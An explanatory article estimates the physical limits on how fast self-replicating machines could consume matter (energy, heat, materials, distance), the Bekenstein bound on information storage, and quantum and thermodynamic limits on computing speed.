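# Limits on how fast a self-replicating machine could consume matter

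## What sets the speed of a self-copying machine

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is any system that makes copies of itself from the matter around it. The term covers living cells, proposed robot factories that would mine their own ore, and whole industrial economies, whose mines, steelworks and machine shops can together build more of each. Since each copy can make further copies, the population grows exponentially as long as nothing limits it. A one-kilogram replicator that kept doubling every hour would reach the mass of the Earth in 82 hours. Some bacteria double even faster. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) reports a doubling time of about 600 seconds for *Vibrio natriegens*, the fastest known. Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years without consuming the Earth, so some limit must stop their exponential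 growth early.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying in the late 1940s. His machine, as the history *From Idea to Reality* describes it, had a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that carried a description of the machine. The building unit read the tape as instructions and assembled a new machine. The copying unit then duplicated the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine received the duplicate. Using the tape twice avoided an endless regress, in which a description would have to contain a description of itself. Cells have a similar division of labour. Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, matches the builder to ribosomes, which assemble proteins, the copier to the enzyme RNA polymerase, and the tape to the genetic code. (Physics caps the information that a region of given size and energy can hold, a limit known as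 the Bekenstein bound, but a blueprint of this kind comes nowhere near it.)

Von Neumann's design left out fuel, energy and repair, which largely determine a self-copying machine's speed. He did remark that calling an automaton fast or slow means nothing unless its surroundings are specified. The engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 estimate, reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), shows how speed depends on surroundings. His device has a billion atoms and places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there are 68 billion devices. In less than a day they weigh a ton, and at the same pace they would outweigh the Earth in under two days. But the devices float in a bottle of chemicals, and another account of them in the same book specifies a "special chemical bath" from which they absorb what they need, which takes the place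 of all the mining, refining and transport.

People who study the long-term future want to know how fast a machine could really copy itself because many of their forecasts assume a rate. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, criticises the common claim that nanotechnology and Dyson swarms (clouds of solar collectors around a star) would follow within a few years of automating AI research. It finds that people have thought hard about how capable the AI systems might become, but rarely about how difficult these technologies are to build.

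### Growth rates and doubling times

A population of replicators with mass M(0) at the start has, after a time t, the mass

M(t) = M(0)·exp(λt).

The growth rate λ has units of "per second", "per day" or "per year". The doubling time is (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.693/λ. The time to grow by a factor of e (about 2.718) is 1/λ, which is about 1.44 times as long. A growth rate of 0.8 per year means a doubling about every ten months and growth of 123 percent over the year, not 80 percent.

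Published estimates use both generation time, the time one replicator takes to make one copy, and doubling time, often calling either one "replication time". The right choice depends on when a new machine starts to work. If the copy does nothing until it is complete, and parent and copy then start the next round together, the population doubles once per generation. Drexler counted this way. If new parts start working as soon as they are in place, as when a factory extends itself one machine tool at a time, the population grows by a factor of e per generation and doubles in 0.693 of that time. Freitas and Merkle use this second form for interstellar probes with a replication time of 500 years, so the probe population doubles every 347 years. With a replication time of one hour, growth by a factor of e per hour gives a final mass after 82 hours about 85 billion times larger than doubling every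 hour does.

Real replicators can be more complicated than either rule describes. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), a review of how bacteria grow, treats the cell as a crowd of molecular machines that work at the same time and copy one another. Growth is still exponential, but the doubling time does not follow simply from the time needed to make one copy.

The Earth's mass is 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms, or about 2⁸² kilograms, so a one-kilogram replicator would need about 82 doublings to match it. Halfway through, after 41 doublings, the replicators weigh 2.2 billion tonnes and have used up less than a cubic kilometre of rock. Ten doublings from the end, 99.9 percent of the planet remains. The last doubling consumes half of it. The starting mass makes little difference, since a one-tonne seed saves only ten doublings.

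### The energy limit

Suppose that each kilogram of replicator can put p watts into copying, and that turning one kilogram of raw matter into one kilogram of replicator takes e joules. This e is the conversion energy and has nothing to do with the number 2.718. In one second, a population of mass M spends at most pM joules on copying, which yields at most pM/e kilograms of new replicator. The growth rate therefore obeys

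λ ≤ p/e.

A larger population grows no faster in percentage terms unless it also has more power per kilogram, because the total mass cancels out. The ratio e/p is the time a machine needs to gather enough energy to copy its own mass, which for a power system is the energy payback time. The doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.693 times this ratio.

A machine that puts 10 watts per kilogram into copying, with a conversion energy of 100 megajoules per kilogram, has a growth rate p/e of 10⁻⁷ per second, or 0.0086 per day. Its mass doubles in about 80 days, and 82 doublings take 18 years. To double every hour at the same conversion energy, the machine would need 19 kilowatts for each kilogram of its own mass. It would need less power if its product took less energy to make. The growth yields that Mehta and Kondev report for single-celled organisms amount to roughly 10 megajoules per kilogram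 of dry cell, which would reduce the requirement to 1.9 kilowatts per kilogram.

The supply of power also limits how fast the machines can copy themselves. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. The hourly doubler, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, would need all of it after 43 doublings, when the population weighed nine billion tonnes, less than two trillionths of the planet's mass. From then on, a population that lives on sunlight could no longer double every hour, because p falls as more machines share a fixed supply. To keep up that rate through its last doubling, the population would need more than 200 times the Sun's entire output for an hour.

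### Heat, materials, imports and delays

Freitas and Merkle write that continuous exponential growth requires plentiful material, energy and information, unrestricted waste disposal, no geometric obstacles to placing or moving the machines, and low mortality. The first limit a population reaches sets its actual growth rate.

**Heat.** A replicator that burned nuclear fuel would escape the sunlight limit, but it would still have to get rid of its heat. In space, or on a whole planet, heat can leave in the long run only as radiation, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the most that a surface can radiate:

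P = σAT⁴,

where A is the area in square metres, T the temperature in kelvins and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvins, a warm day, that is 459 watts per square metre, or 2.3 × 10¹⁷ watts for the Earth's whole surface. The waste heat limit is the highest rate of conversion at which the heat can still escape at a tolerable temperature. If all the conversion energy ended up as heat, and the surface had no sunlight to shed as well, replicators that needed 100 megajoules per kilogram would take about 80 million years to convert the Earth at 300 kelvins. The fourth power makes hot machines far better off. At 1,000 kelvins, when the ground would glow red, the time falls to about 650,000 years. Extra radiating surface would shorten it too.

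Researchers dispute whether thermodynamics also sets a universal minimum on the heat released at a given copying speed. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived a lower bound on the heat a self-replicator must release, in terms of its growth rate, internal entropy and durability. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, rejects the usual reading of that result. He argues that a replicator that obeys thermodynamics cannot both multiply and decay back into its original ingredients. If it decays into other waste products instead, he argues, growth and decay are separate processes, and no universal law relates the heat they release to their rates. The dispute does not affect the estimates for the Earth, because they start from an assumed conversion energy.

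A machine stops copying itself when it runs out of any essential ingredient, however much it has of the others. Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, lists world copper reserves, meaning ore worth mining today, at 980 million tonnes. A replicator that was one percent copper would use them up after 46 doublings from one kilogram. The wider class of known copper resources, 1,500 million tonnes, would add less than one doubling. After that, the replicator would have to mine poorer rock, at a higher conversion energy, or change its design. Binder expects substitution to get around some shortages, for example by extracting iodine from seawater.

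Few proposed replicators make all their parts locally. If a machine makes 90 percent of its mass locally (its closure) and imports the rest, each tonne of imports allows ten tonnes of new machines. A fixed yearly shipment then adds the same mass of machines each year, so growth is linear however large the population becomes.

**Delays.** A new machine contributes nothing while its parts are in a furnace or on a train. If it starts work a time L after the energy for it is spent, the inequality tightens to

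λ ≤ (p/e)·exp(−λL),

because the working population of today paid for its copies when it was smaller. With a delay of 30 days, the machine that doubled in 80 days now takes 99. The penalty grows with speed. Give the same machine a hundred times the power and, without the delay, it would double in 19 hours. With the delay it takes nearly nine days.

### Distance and growth from the edge

Exponential growth requires every member of the population to keep finding fresh matter, which soon becomes impossible on a surface. Freitas and Merkle describe identical square units that sit edge to edge, each of which builds copies on its free sides. The population doubles for four generations, but by then the units in the middle have neighbours on all sides, and only those at the boundary can keep building. The boundary lengthens as the square root of the area, so the number of units grows quadratically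 with the number of generations. In one layout, there are 2n² − 6n + 8 units after n generations. That gives 148 units after ten generations, compared with 1,024 from continued doubling, and 12,964 after 82 generations, compared with about 5 × 10²⁴.

Planting many seeds far apart postpones the change, until the colonies meet. Ecologists often describe the slowdown with the logistic equation,

dN/dt = R·N·(1 − N/K),

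in which N is the number of replicators, R the unhindered growth rate and K the largest number that the environment can support. Growth is close to exponential while N is small and falls to zero as N approaches K.

Machines that can move do better, but their top speed still limits the colony's growth. If a flat colony has uniform density and its area grows exponentially at rate λ, its radius R grows at half that rate, so its edge must advance at λR/2. Beyond a radius of 2v/λ, this exceeds the machines' top speed v. The colony can then spread only at v, and its area grows as the square of time. Machines that double every hour and travel at one metre per second would reach this limit at a radius of about ten kilometres, and would then need about 230 days to reach the far side of the Earth. In three dimensions, the critical radius is 3v/λ, and the colony's volume then grows as the cube of time.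 Freitas and Merkle's interstellar probes, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would reach the critical radius about 150 light-years from their starting point.

### Engineering friction

Actual machines fall short of the physical limits because of engineering friction, which here means imported parts, wear, transport, construction delays, imperfect processes and poor ores. Some of these raise the conversion energy. The thermodynamic minimum energy needed to make a material from its natural sources is the Gibbs free energy, which Binder finds to be between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram for most materials. The best iron and aluminium plants already come within about a factor of two of this minimum. Copper production is much further from it, because miners must process some 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and crushing that rock takes far more energy than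 the chemistry.

Wear slows growth because the growth rate is the rate at which machines are copied minus the rate at which they fail. If the machines in the 80-day example failed at random after an average of one year's service, the growth rate would fall from about 3.2 per year to 2.2, and the doubling time would increase to 117 days.

An industrial economy's maximum growth rate before subtracting friction, also called the von Neumann growth rate, is how fast it would grow if it reinvested all its output in copying its own equipment. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* estimates this rate at 0.79 per year for present-day American production methods, assuming that robots and computers do all the work and factories run at emergency capacity. Poorer metal ores would lower the rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

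## How much information a kilogram can hold

Every self-copying machine has to carry its own description, which takes up part of the machine. Bekenstein and Schiffer state the general rule in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*: "Information must take up space, must weigh, and its flux must be limited."

A memory with W distinguishable states can store log₂W bits. Entropy, S = k ln W, measures the same quantity in units set by Boltzmann's constant, k, so one bit corresponds to 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. Any upper limit on an object's entropy therefore also limits its memory.

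The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed such a limit in 1981, in *Universal upper bound on the entropy-to-energy ratio for bounded systems*. If an object has total energy E and fits inside a sphere of radius R, then

S ≤ 2πkRE/(ħc),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. The energy includes the object's rest energy, mc², which for everyday things is nearly all of it. In bits, the Bekenstein bound becomes

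I ≤ 2πcmR/(ħ ln 2) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁴³ × m × R,

with m in kilograms and R in metres. A one-litre ball has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so a kilogram of matter that fills it can hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

### Lowering a box into a black hole

Bekenstein derived the bound from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy never decreases. Black holes seem to break this law, since a cup of tea that falls into one takes its entropy out of everyone's reach. In 1972, as a graduate student, Bekenstein had proposed a remedy. The hole itself has an entropy, proportional to the area A of its horizon, the surface from behind which nothing returns. Stephen Hawking's discovery in 1974 that black holes radiate fixed the constant of proportionality:

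S = kc³A/(4ħG),

where G is Newton's gravitational constant. According to the generalized second law, this entropy and the ordinary entropy outside the hole never decrease in total. The tea must therefore enlarge the horizon by enough to make up for its own disappearance.

Bekenstein then looked for a way to put a box into a black hole while enlarging the hole's horizon as little as possible. The steps below follow Bousso's *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2018), and the change in horizon area comes from Bekenstein's *Black holes and information theory*.

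1. Take a box of energy E, radius R and entropy S, and a black hole whose radius r is much larger than the box. Dropping the box from far away would add all of E to the hole, and the horizon would grow far more than the second law requires.
2. Lower the box slowly on a string instead. Its weight does work at the upper end, as a sinking weight drives a clock, so less energy remains to fall into the hole. At a small distance d above the horizon, only the fraction d/(2r) of E is left.
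3. The centre of the box can come no closer than R, because at that point its lower side touches the horizon. The remaining energy is then ER/(2r). For a one-litre ball and a black hole of ten solar masses, about 30 kilometres in radius, this is a millionth of the original energy.
4. Let go of the box. The hole gains the energy ER/(2r), and its horizon area grows by 8πGER/c⁴. The radius of the hole has cancelled out.
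5. Multiply by kc³/(4ħG) to find the hole's gain in entropy, which is 2πkRE/(ħc). Newton's constant cancels too. The box's entropy S has vanished from the outside world, so the second law holds only if S is no larger than this gain.

The result contains neither the gravitational constant G nor any property of the black hole, so it should apply to a memory chip on a desk. Bousso considers this very significant. Other physicists found it suspicious, and physicists argued heatedly over the bound through the 1980s and 1990s.

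### The buoyancy objection

William Unruh and Robert Wald objected in 1982 that the third step leaves out the radiation around the hole. Close to the horizon this radiation forms a hot "thermal atmosphere", which pushes a slowly lowered box upwards as water pushes up a ship. *Comment on entropy bounds and the generalized second law* (Pelath and Wald, 1999) explains that the best place to release the box is therefore its floating point, some distance above the horizon. A box released there still has enough energy to make the horizon grow as much as the second law requires. If so, the law holds without any new limit on S, and the derivation fails.

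In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein replied that buoyancy becomes important only when the box is about its own length from the horizon. Correcting for it gives the same formula with a somewhat larger coefficient, as does a version of the experiment in which the box falls freely and has no buoyancy acting on it. *Quantum buoyancy, generalized second law, and higher-dimensional entropy bounds* (2011) derives a bound only 10 percent weaker than the original, valid even for systems as small as atomic nuclei.

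Ten percent doesn't matter for a limit that even a kilogram of DNA falls short of by about eighteen orders of magnitude. Bousso nevertheless concludes that Unruh and Wald were right on the logical point, because quantum field theory already has the properties needed to protect the second law. The bound therefore needed a proof that didn't rely on black holes.

### Counterexamples and definitions

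Such a proof first required settling the definitions of R, E and S. Page (2018), in *The Bekenstein Bound*, collects systems that break the bound under one definition or another. One has n thin, nested conducting shells. A single photon can occupy any of 3n low-energy states, three for each shell, so its entropy is k ln(3n). Adding shells raises the entropy without limit, while the photon's energy hardly changes.

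Bekenstein answered that the calculation leaves out the mass of the onion's shells. A shell needs enough charged particles to keep an electromagnetic wave on one side, and those particles have mass. When he included it, the bound 2πRE/(ħc) came to more than 2n⁴ for n layers. For ten layers, the bound is over 20,000, while the photon entropy is ln 30, or 3.4, in units of k. He therefore restricted the bound to complete systems, including their containers.

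Page replied that a complete quantum system has no edge. The electron in a hydrogen atom has some chance, however small, of being at any distance from the nucleus, so a sphere that encloses all of it must be infinitely large, and the bound then holds but sets no finite limit. He also tried defining R as the radius beyond which every measurement gives the same results as in empty space. With that definition, the bound fails for some mixtures of empty space with an extremely faint disturbance, but in the cases he calculated it fails only when 2πRE/(ħc) is below 0.000115. For a kilogram in a litre the same quantity is about 10⁴², and in that range Page expects ordinary radiation to obey the bound easily.

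Particle species posed a more awkward problem. If nature had N distinct kinds of photon with the same properties, a box with one photon of unknown kind would have an entropy of k ln N, and new kinds would raise the entropy without adding energy. For a photon whose wavelength equals the diameter of the box, about 370 million kinds would break the bound. Some physicists replied that nature has few light species, perhaps because of the bound itself. In 2003 Marolf, Minic and Ross found a better answer. Even empty space has quantum fluctuations, and an observer who can reach only part of space sees them as noise in every species. More species make it harder to distinguish one extra particle from the noise, so the entropy that the particle adds levels off at the value the bound allows.

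### Casini's proof

*Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (Casini, 2008) turned this idea into a general proof. Quantum field theory assigns infinite entropy to any sharply bounded region, even an empty one, because the fields just inside the boundary are entangled with those just outside. The energy has a similar infinity, and *Energy Conditions and Quantum Information* (2025) therefore calls the original inequality ill-defined. Casini removed both infinities by subtracting the values for empty space.

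Let ρ be the state of the fields in the region and ρ₀ the state of the vacuum there. The entropy of the contents is then

ΔS = S(ρ) − S(ρ₀).

For the energy side, he wrote the vacuum state in the form of a thermal state, ρ₀ = exp(−K)/tr exp(−K), which defines an energy-like quantity K. Let ΔK be the average of K in the state ρ minus its average in the vacuum. Substituting the definitions, in units where k = 1, gives

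ΔK − ΔS = tr(ρ ln ρ) − tr(ρ ln ρ₀).

The right-hand side is the relative entropy of the two states, which measures how well an experiment in the region could tell them apart. It is zero if the states are identical and positive otherwise, so ΔS ≤ ΔK.

This becomes Bekenstein's formula when the region is half of all space. K is then the energy density multiplied by 2π/(ħc) times the distance from the boundary, so an object at a distance R has a ΔK of about 2πRE/(ħc). Casini's version gives a tighter limit for a spherical region of radius R and fields with no length scale of their own. An object at the centre then has a ΔK of πRE/(ħc), half the usual limit. For most other shapes and fields, K has no simple form.

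Casini concluded that the bound adds no new restriction to quantum field theory. *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) likewise finds that the physics behind the bound is "simply quantum mechanics and special relativity". This makes the limit on memory more secure, because exceeding it would require one of those two theories to be wrong.

### Recent work on what the bound limits

Casini's subtracted entropy can be negative, so it is hard to interpret as a number of stored bits. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, therefore studied communication, where information has a precise meaning. A stationary sender, Alice, encodes messages in particles of several species. The receiver, Bob, accelerates at a constant rate, which confines him to part of space and surrounds him with thermal noise. Hayden and Wang calculated that the rates at which Alice can send him ordinary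 bits and qubits (quantum bits) both obey the bound.

The bound does not limit zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource than qubits that is useful for tasks such as testing whether a received quantum state matches a particular one. Alice can send more and more zero-bits as the number of species increases, however strong the noise. But the bound applies to zero-bits if Alice, too, has limited space and energy. That seems to be the case for a machine that writes and reads its blueprint inside its own body.

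The latest proofs are closer to Bekenstein's original wording. Hollands, Longo and Morsella (2026), in *Bekenstein's bound for wave packets*, show that S ≤ 2πRE for a wave packet confined to a region of width 2R, where S and E are the entropy and energy inside the region and ħ, c and k equal one. *Relative entropy for λφ⁴ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) derives the same inequality for a field that interacts with itself. Theorists have also begun to use the bound to judge theories of gravity. *How Much Geometry Does Horizon Entropy Determine?* (2026) shows that if a black hole's entropy grew faster than its area while G stayed fixed, every black hole above the tiny Planck scale would break the bound.

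### The area bound

Gerard 't Hooft and Leonard Susskind proposed a second limit, which depends on size alone:

S ≤ πkc³R²/(ħG).

This area bound, or holographic bound, equals the entropy of a black hole of radius R. It follows from the Bekenstein bound for a sphere, as *Bounds on the Entropy* (1983) noted. A sphere of radius R can contain at most the energy Rc⁴/(2G) before it becomes a black hole, and substituting that energy into Bekenstein's formula gives the area bound. Black holes reach both limits exactly. The simple area formula fails in some settings, such as collapsing regions of space, and Bousso has replaced it with a more general bound on the entropy that converging light rays cross.

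The area bound allows the one-litre ball 6.7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, but the ball could hold that many only if it were a black hole with seven times the mass of the Earth. For a single kilogram, the Bekenstein bound is the relevant limit because it is lower by a factor of 4 × 10²⁵.

Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole would not help, because the Bekenstein bound shrinks with the radius. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and an entropy of 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five petabytes. It would also evaporate in roughly 10⁻¹⁶ seconds.

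### One kilogram in one litre

Ordinary objects cannot come near the Bekenstein bound. For a one-litre ball, the bound allows one bit for every 5.6 × 10⁻²⁶ joules. That is the energy of a radio photon with a wavelength of 3.5 metres, too long to fit in a ball 12 centimetres across. Photons with wavelengths short enough to fit have more energy, so each bit takes more energy. If the whole kilogram were turned into light inside the ball, Page's formula for hot radiation gives a temperature of about 600 million degrees and an entropy of 2 × 10³¹ bits, a hundred-billionth of the bound. *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems* (Bekenstein, 2014) shows more generally that, at a fixed volume or pressure, the ratio of entropy to energy has a single maximum, which quantum mechanics limits to a value usually far below the Bekenstein bound.

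A kilogram of water at room temperature has an entropy of about 4 × 10²⁶ bits, or 12 bits per molecule. Graphite has about one bit per atom. These figures are the amount of information needed to specify the material's exact microscopic state. Nobody could use that state as memory, because heat constantly changes it.

DNA, which already works as a memory, encodes two bits in each base pair. A base pair weighs about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁴ kilograms, so a kilogram of DNA could hold 1.9 × 10²⁴ bits, or 230 billion terabytes. Practical DNA storage holds less because it needs spare copies, address labels and error correction.

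The densest electronic memories hold tens of millions of times less information per kilogram than DNA. A two-terabyte microSD card weighs about a quarter of a gram, so four thousand of them make a kilogram. They fit in a litre and hold 6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits, more than the one-kilogram black hole does. Nine of the 246-terabyte solid-state drives that Kioxia announced in 2025 would also fit in a litre, and they hold a comparable 1.8 × 10¹⁶ bits.

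| One kilogram in one litre | Bits | Doublings beyond microSD cards |
|---|---|---|
| microSD cards | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0 |
| DNA | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 25 |
| Water at room temperature (entropy) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 33 |
| Pure radiation (entropy) | 2 × 10³¹ | 48 |
| Bekenstein bound | 1.6 × 10⁴² | 84 |

### Storage limits and the speed of growth

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information an object can store. It has no time term, so it does not limit how fast a replicator can consume matter. That rate depends on how quickly machines can gather energy, shed heat and rearrange atoms. The bound also does not tighten as the population grows, because each new machine adds the mass and space needed to store its own copy of the blueprint.

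A related limit does contain time. A signal needs at least 2R/c to cross a sphere of radius R at the speed of light. As *Genesis*, a paper on the early universe, explains, dividing the storage bound by this time gives a maximum rate of information processing. The radius cancels, leaving

πE/(ħ ln 2) bits per second.

Bekenstein proposed this as a limit on the transfer of information. Hans Bremermann had earlier derived a limit of the same form from a different argument, which drew heavy criticism. Bekenstein and Schiffer consider his result partly vindicated, mainly for short bursts. The capacity of a steady channel rises only with the square root of its power P, roughly as √(P/ħ) bits per second. A separate bound limits how many operations a computer can perform each second.

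Neither limit matters much for copying. For a bacterium with a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and a radius of 10⁻⁶ metres, the storage bound is 2.6 × 10²² bits, while its genome of about five million base pairs holds 10⁷ bits. The transfer limit is 4 × 10³⁶ bits per second, but copying such a genome in the 600 seconds that *Vibrio natriegens* takes to double requires only about 17,000 bits per second. Most of the energy counted in that transfer limit is unavailable because it is in the cell's mass. Even so, a steady channel using a trillionth of a watt could carry about 10¹¹ bits per second, several million times what the cell needs.

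Denser storage would barely speed up the cell's replication. One copy of its genome makes up about half a percent of its mass, so even with a weightless genome the cell would still have to build the other 99.5 percent. The bound would restrict the blueprint only in a far smaller machine. At the density of water, it allows 10⁷ bits in a speck with a radius of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which is about the size of an atom and far smaller than any replicator that known chemistry could build.

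Storage limits matter for growth if the demand for memory is growing. A civilisation that wants more memory can convert more kilograms of matter or pack more bits into each kilogram, which saves matter but has a limit. Moving from microSD cards to DNA would double the bits per kilogram 25 times, and even the unreachable Bekenstein bound is only 84 doublings above microSD cards. A one-kilogram replicator goes through 82 doublings, almost as many, before its descendants outweigh the Earth. The hypothetical machines that double every 80 days would complete 25 doublings in five and a half years, which would increase their total memory as much as switching from flash memory to DNA.

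Once a material holds as much information as it can, more capacity requires more matter or more space. Adding only space helps less than adding matter. Doubling the radius of the region that holds a kilogram doubles the Bekenstein bound, but raises the entropy of a kilogram of radiation by only 68 percent. A solid memory gains no capacity from extra space unless matter fills it, so doubling its capacity takes twice the mass.

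## How fast a kilogram can compute

A computing system that spread over a planet would turn matter into processors, and how much matter it needed would depend on how much computing each kilogram can do. Quantum mechanics limits a kilogram to about 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but any machine made of atoms would overheat at a far lower speed.

### Energy and the speed of a single step

Physicists call two quantum states orthogonal if a measurement can always tell them apart. A bit that changes from 0 to 1 moves between two such states. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that the change takes a minimum time, which depends only on the system's average energy E above its lowest possible energy:

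t ≥ h/(4E) = πħ/(2E),

where h is Planck's constant and ħ is h/2π.

The proof takes only a few lines. A quantum state is a sum of parts with definite energies Eₙ and weights pₙ, and each part oscillates at a rate set by its energy. The overlap between the starting state and the state after a time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ),

which is zero when the two are orthogonal. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every part of the sum gives

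Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts both vanish. That leaves 4Et/h ≥ 1, which is the theorem.

A system can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) such changes per second. This limit applies to a system that alternates between two states. For a long computation, which passes through many different states, Margolus and Levitin found a maximum half as high, 2E/h. Each extra joule adds at most 3 × 10³³ steps per second to such a computation. If all of a kilogram's rest energy, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, went into computing, the two limits would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ and 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second.

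Bremermann's 1962 limit on computing speed is a computer's rest energy divided by Planck's constant, or 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram. His argument assumed that the uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can measure energy in a given time. That reading of the principle is wrong, but the Margolus–Levitin theorem gives a similar limit without relying on it.

The theorem counts orthogonal states, however, and a computer may not need a new one for every step. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer in which a wave travels along a row of clock positions, one for each step of the program. If the wave is as broad as the program is long, its successive states overlap heavily. The machine then passes through only about three orthogonal states regardless of the number of steps, and the ratio of speed to energy has no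 upper limit. Jordan concluded that a speed limit also requires caps on information density and signal speed. Both caps apply to a kilogram in a litre, so its computing speed should still be limited, but the theorem alone doesn't determine the limit.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a computer can reach the limit. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) points out that a useful computer needs far more structure than a sequence of orthogonal states. 10⁵⁰ is therefore better treated as a rough scale than an exact ceiling.

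### The ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop". He assumed that all its rest energy is available for logic, and that its designers have complete control over its physical state and can shield it from every outside disturbance. It could then perform 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This total does not depend on the machine's design, because dividing the energy among more logic gates slows each gate in proportion.

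The laptop stores 2 × 10³¹ bits in a kilogram of pure radiation at 587 million kelvins, a state that Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Each bit can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. A bit flips about ten billion times in the third of a nanosecond that light needs to cross the laptop, so distant parts of the machine must work almost independently. Compressing the kilogram makes it less parallel but doesn't increase the number of operations it performs per second. Even as a black hole, it would perform the same number, on far fewer bits.

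The laptop fails because it cannot remove errors fast enough. To correct a wrong bit, it must send the information about the error out through its surface. At 587 million kelvins the surface radiates 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and carries away about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second, so no more than roughly one operation in ten billion can go wrong. Even at that error rate, the laptop would radiate away its entire rest energy in about a fifth of a nanosecond and would need new energy just as fast. Lloyd concluded that such a computer would have to run below the quantum limit.

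He also estimated what a kilogram could do with its atoms intact. It contains about 10²⁵ nuclei, each of which might store one bit. Electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons could flip each bit about 10¹⁵ times a second, giving 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a review of the physics of giant computers, notes that much faster switching would involve energies greater than those of the chemical bonds, so the machine would start to break up. Even 10⁴⁰ operations per second may be impossible if each one releases too much heat.

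### The Landauer limit and reversible computing

John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must release some heat. Rolf Landauer corrected him in 1961: only operations that lose information must do so. An AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, and the output does not always reveal what the inputs were. The laws of physics never destroy information, so the missing part must end up in the random motion of molecules, as heat. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

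kT ln 2,

which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvins. A joule can pay for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures at that temperature. If each of Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ operations erased one bit, the kilogram would give off 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 170 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

A colder computer needs less energy to erase each bit, but more radiator area to erase bits at the same rate. At 3 kelvins, close to the temperature of empty space, each erasure takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvins. But a surface that cold radiates very little heat. A square metre of radiator can shed the heat from erasing σT³/(k ln 2) bits each second, which is 1.6 × 10²³ at 300 kelvins and a million times fewer at 3 kelvins.

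Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer need not erase anything. It can keep its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run the program backwards to return its memory to its starting state. According to Sandberg, this takes only modestly more time and memory. An ideal reversible computer would need no power. One proposal used billiard balls that collide on a frictionless table, but Bennett calculated that the faint tides from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the balls within a few hundred collisions. A working machine must be driven forward despite such disturbances, and it wastes less energy when it runs more slowly.

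Earley (2020) proved in *Engines of Parsimony* how much more computing a reversible machine can do by running slower to give off less heat. Suppose reversible processors fill a volume V, run at a speed f, and lose energy in proportion to f at each step. Each processor then gives off heat in proportion to f², so the total heat grows as Vf². This heat must escape through the surface, of area A, which limits f to a constant multiple of √(A/V). The total rate of computing, Vf, therefore grows as √(AV). An irreversible computer loses a fixed amount of energy at each step, so its rate grows only as A. Doubling the radius of a sphere gives it eight times the matter, but only four times the computing rate if it is irreversible and 5.7 times if it is reversible.

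Even a reversible machine erases some information. Sandberg notes that error correction is irreversible because it turns many possible wrong states into one right state. Taking in information from an unpredictable outside world also leads to erasure. Strong energy barriers between the states of a bit make thermal errors rare, so he expects the remaining energy use to be modest.

### Present chips

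*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the peak efficiency of Nvidia's R200, an AI processor, at 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That figure is for operations on four-bit numbers and includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The paper uses 10¹² operations per joule for its own estimates. At that efficiency, a processor that draws a kilowatt would perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Leading accelerators draw 1,000 to 1,200 watts, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), and a full rack of them draws about 120 kilowatts.

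Much of the energy goes into moving data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules) for an operation on 16-bit numbers and about 5,000 femtojoules for reading a single bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as an operation on it, though a chip can spread that energy over many operations by reusing the number.

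| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |
| Typical operation, 2026 | 10⁻¹² | 350 million |
| 16-bit operation, arithmetic only | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
| 4-bit operation, R200 at its peak | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 14 million |
| 8-bit operation that erases ten bits | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10 |
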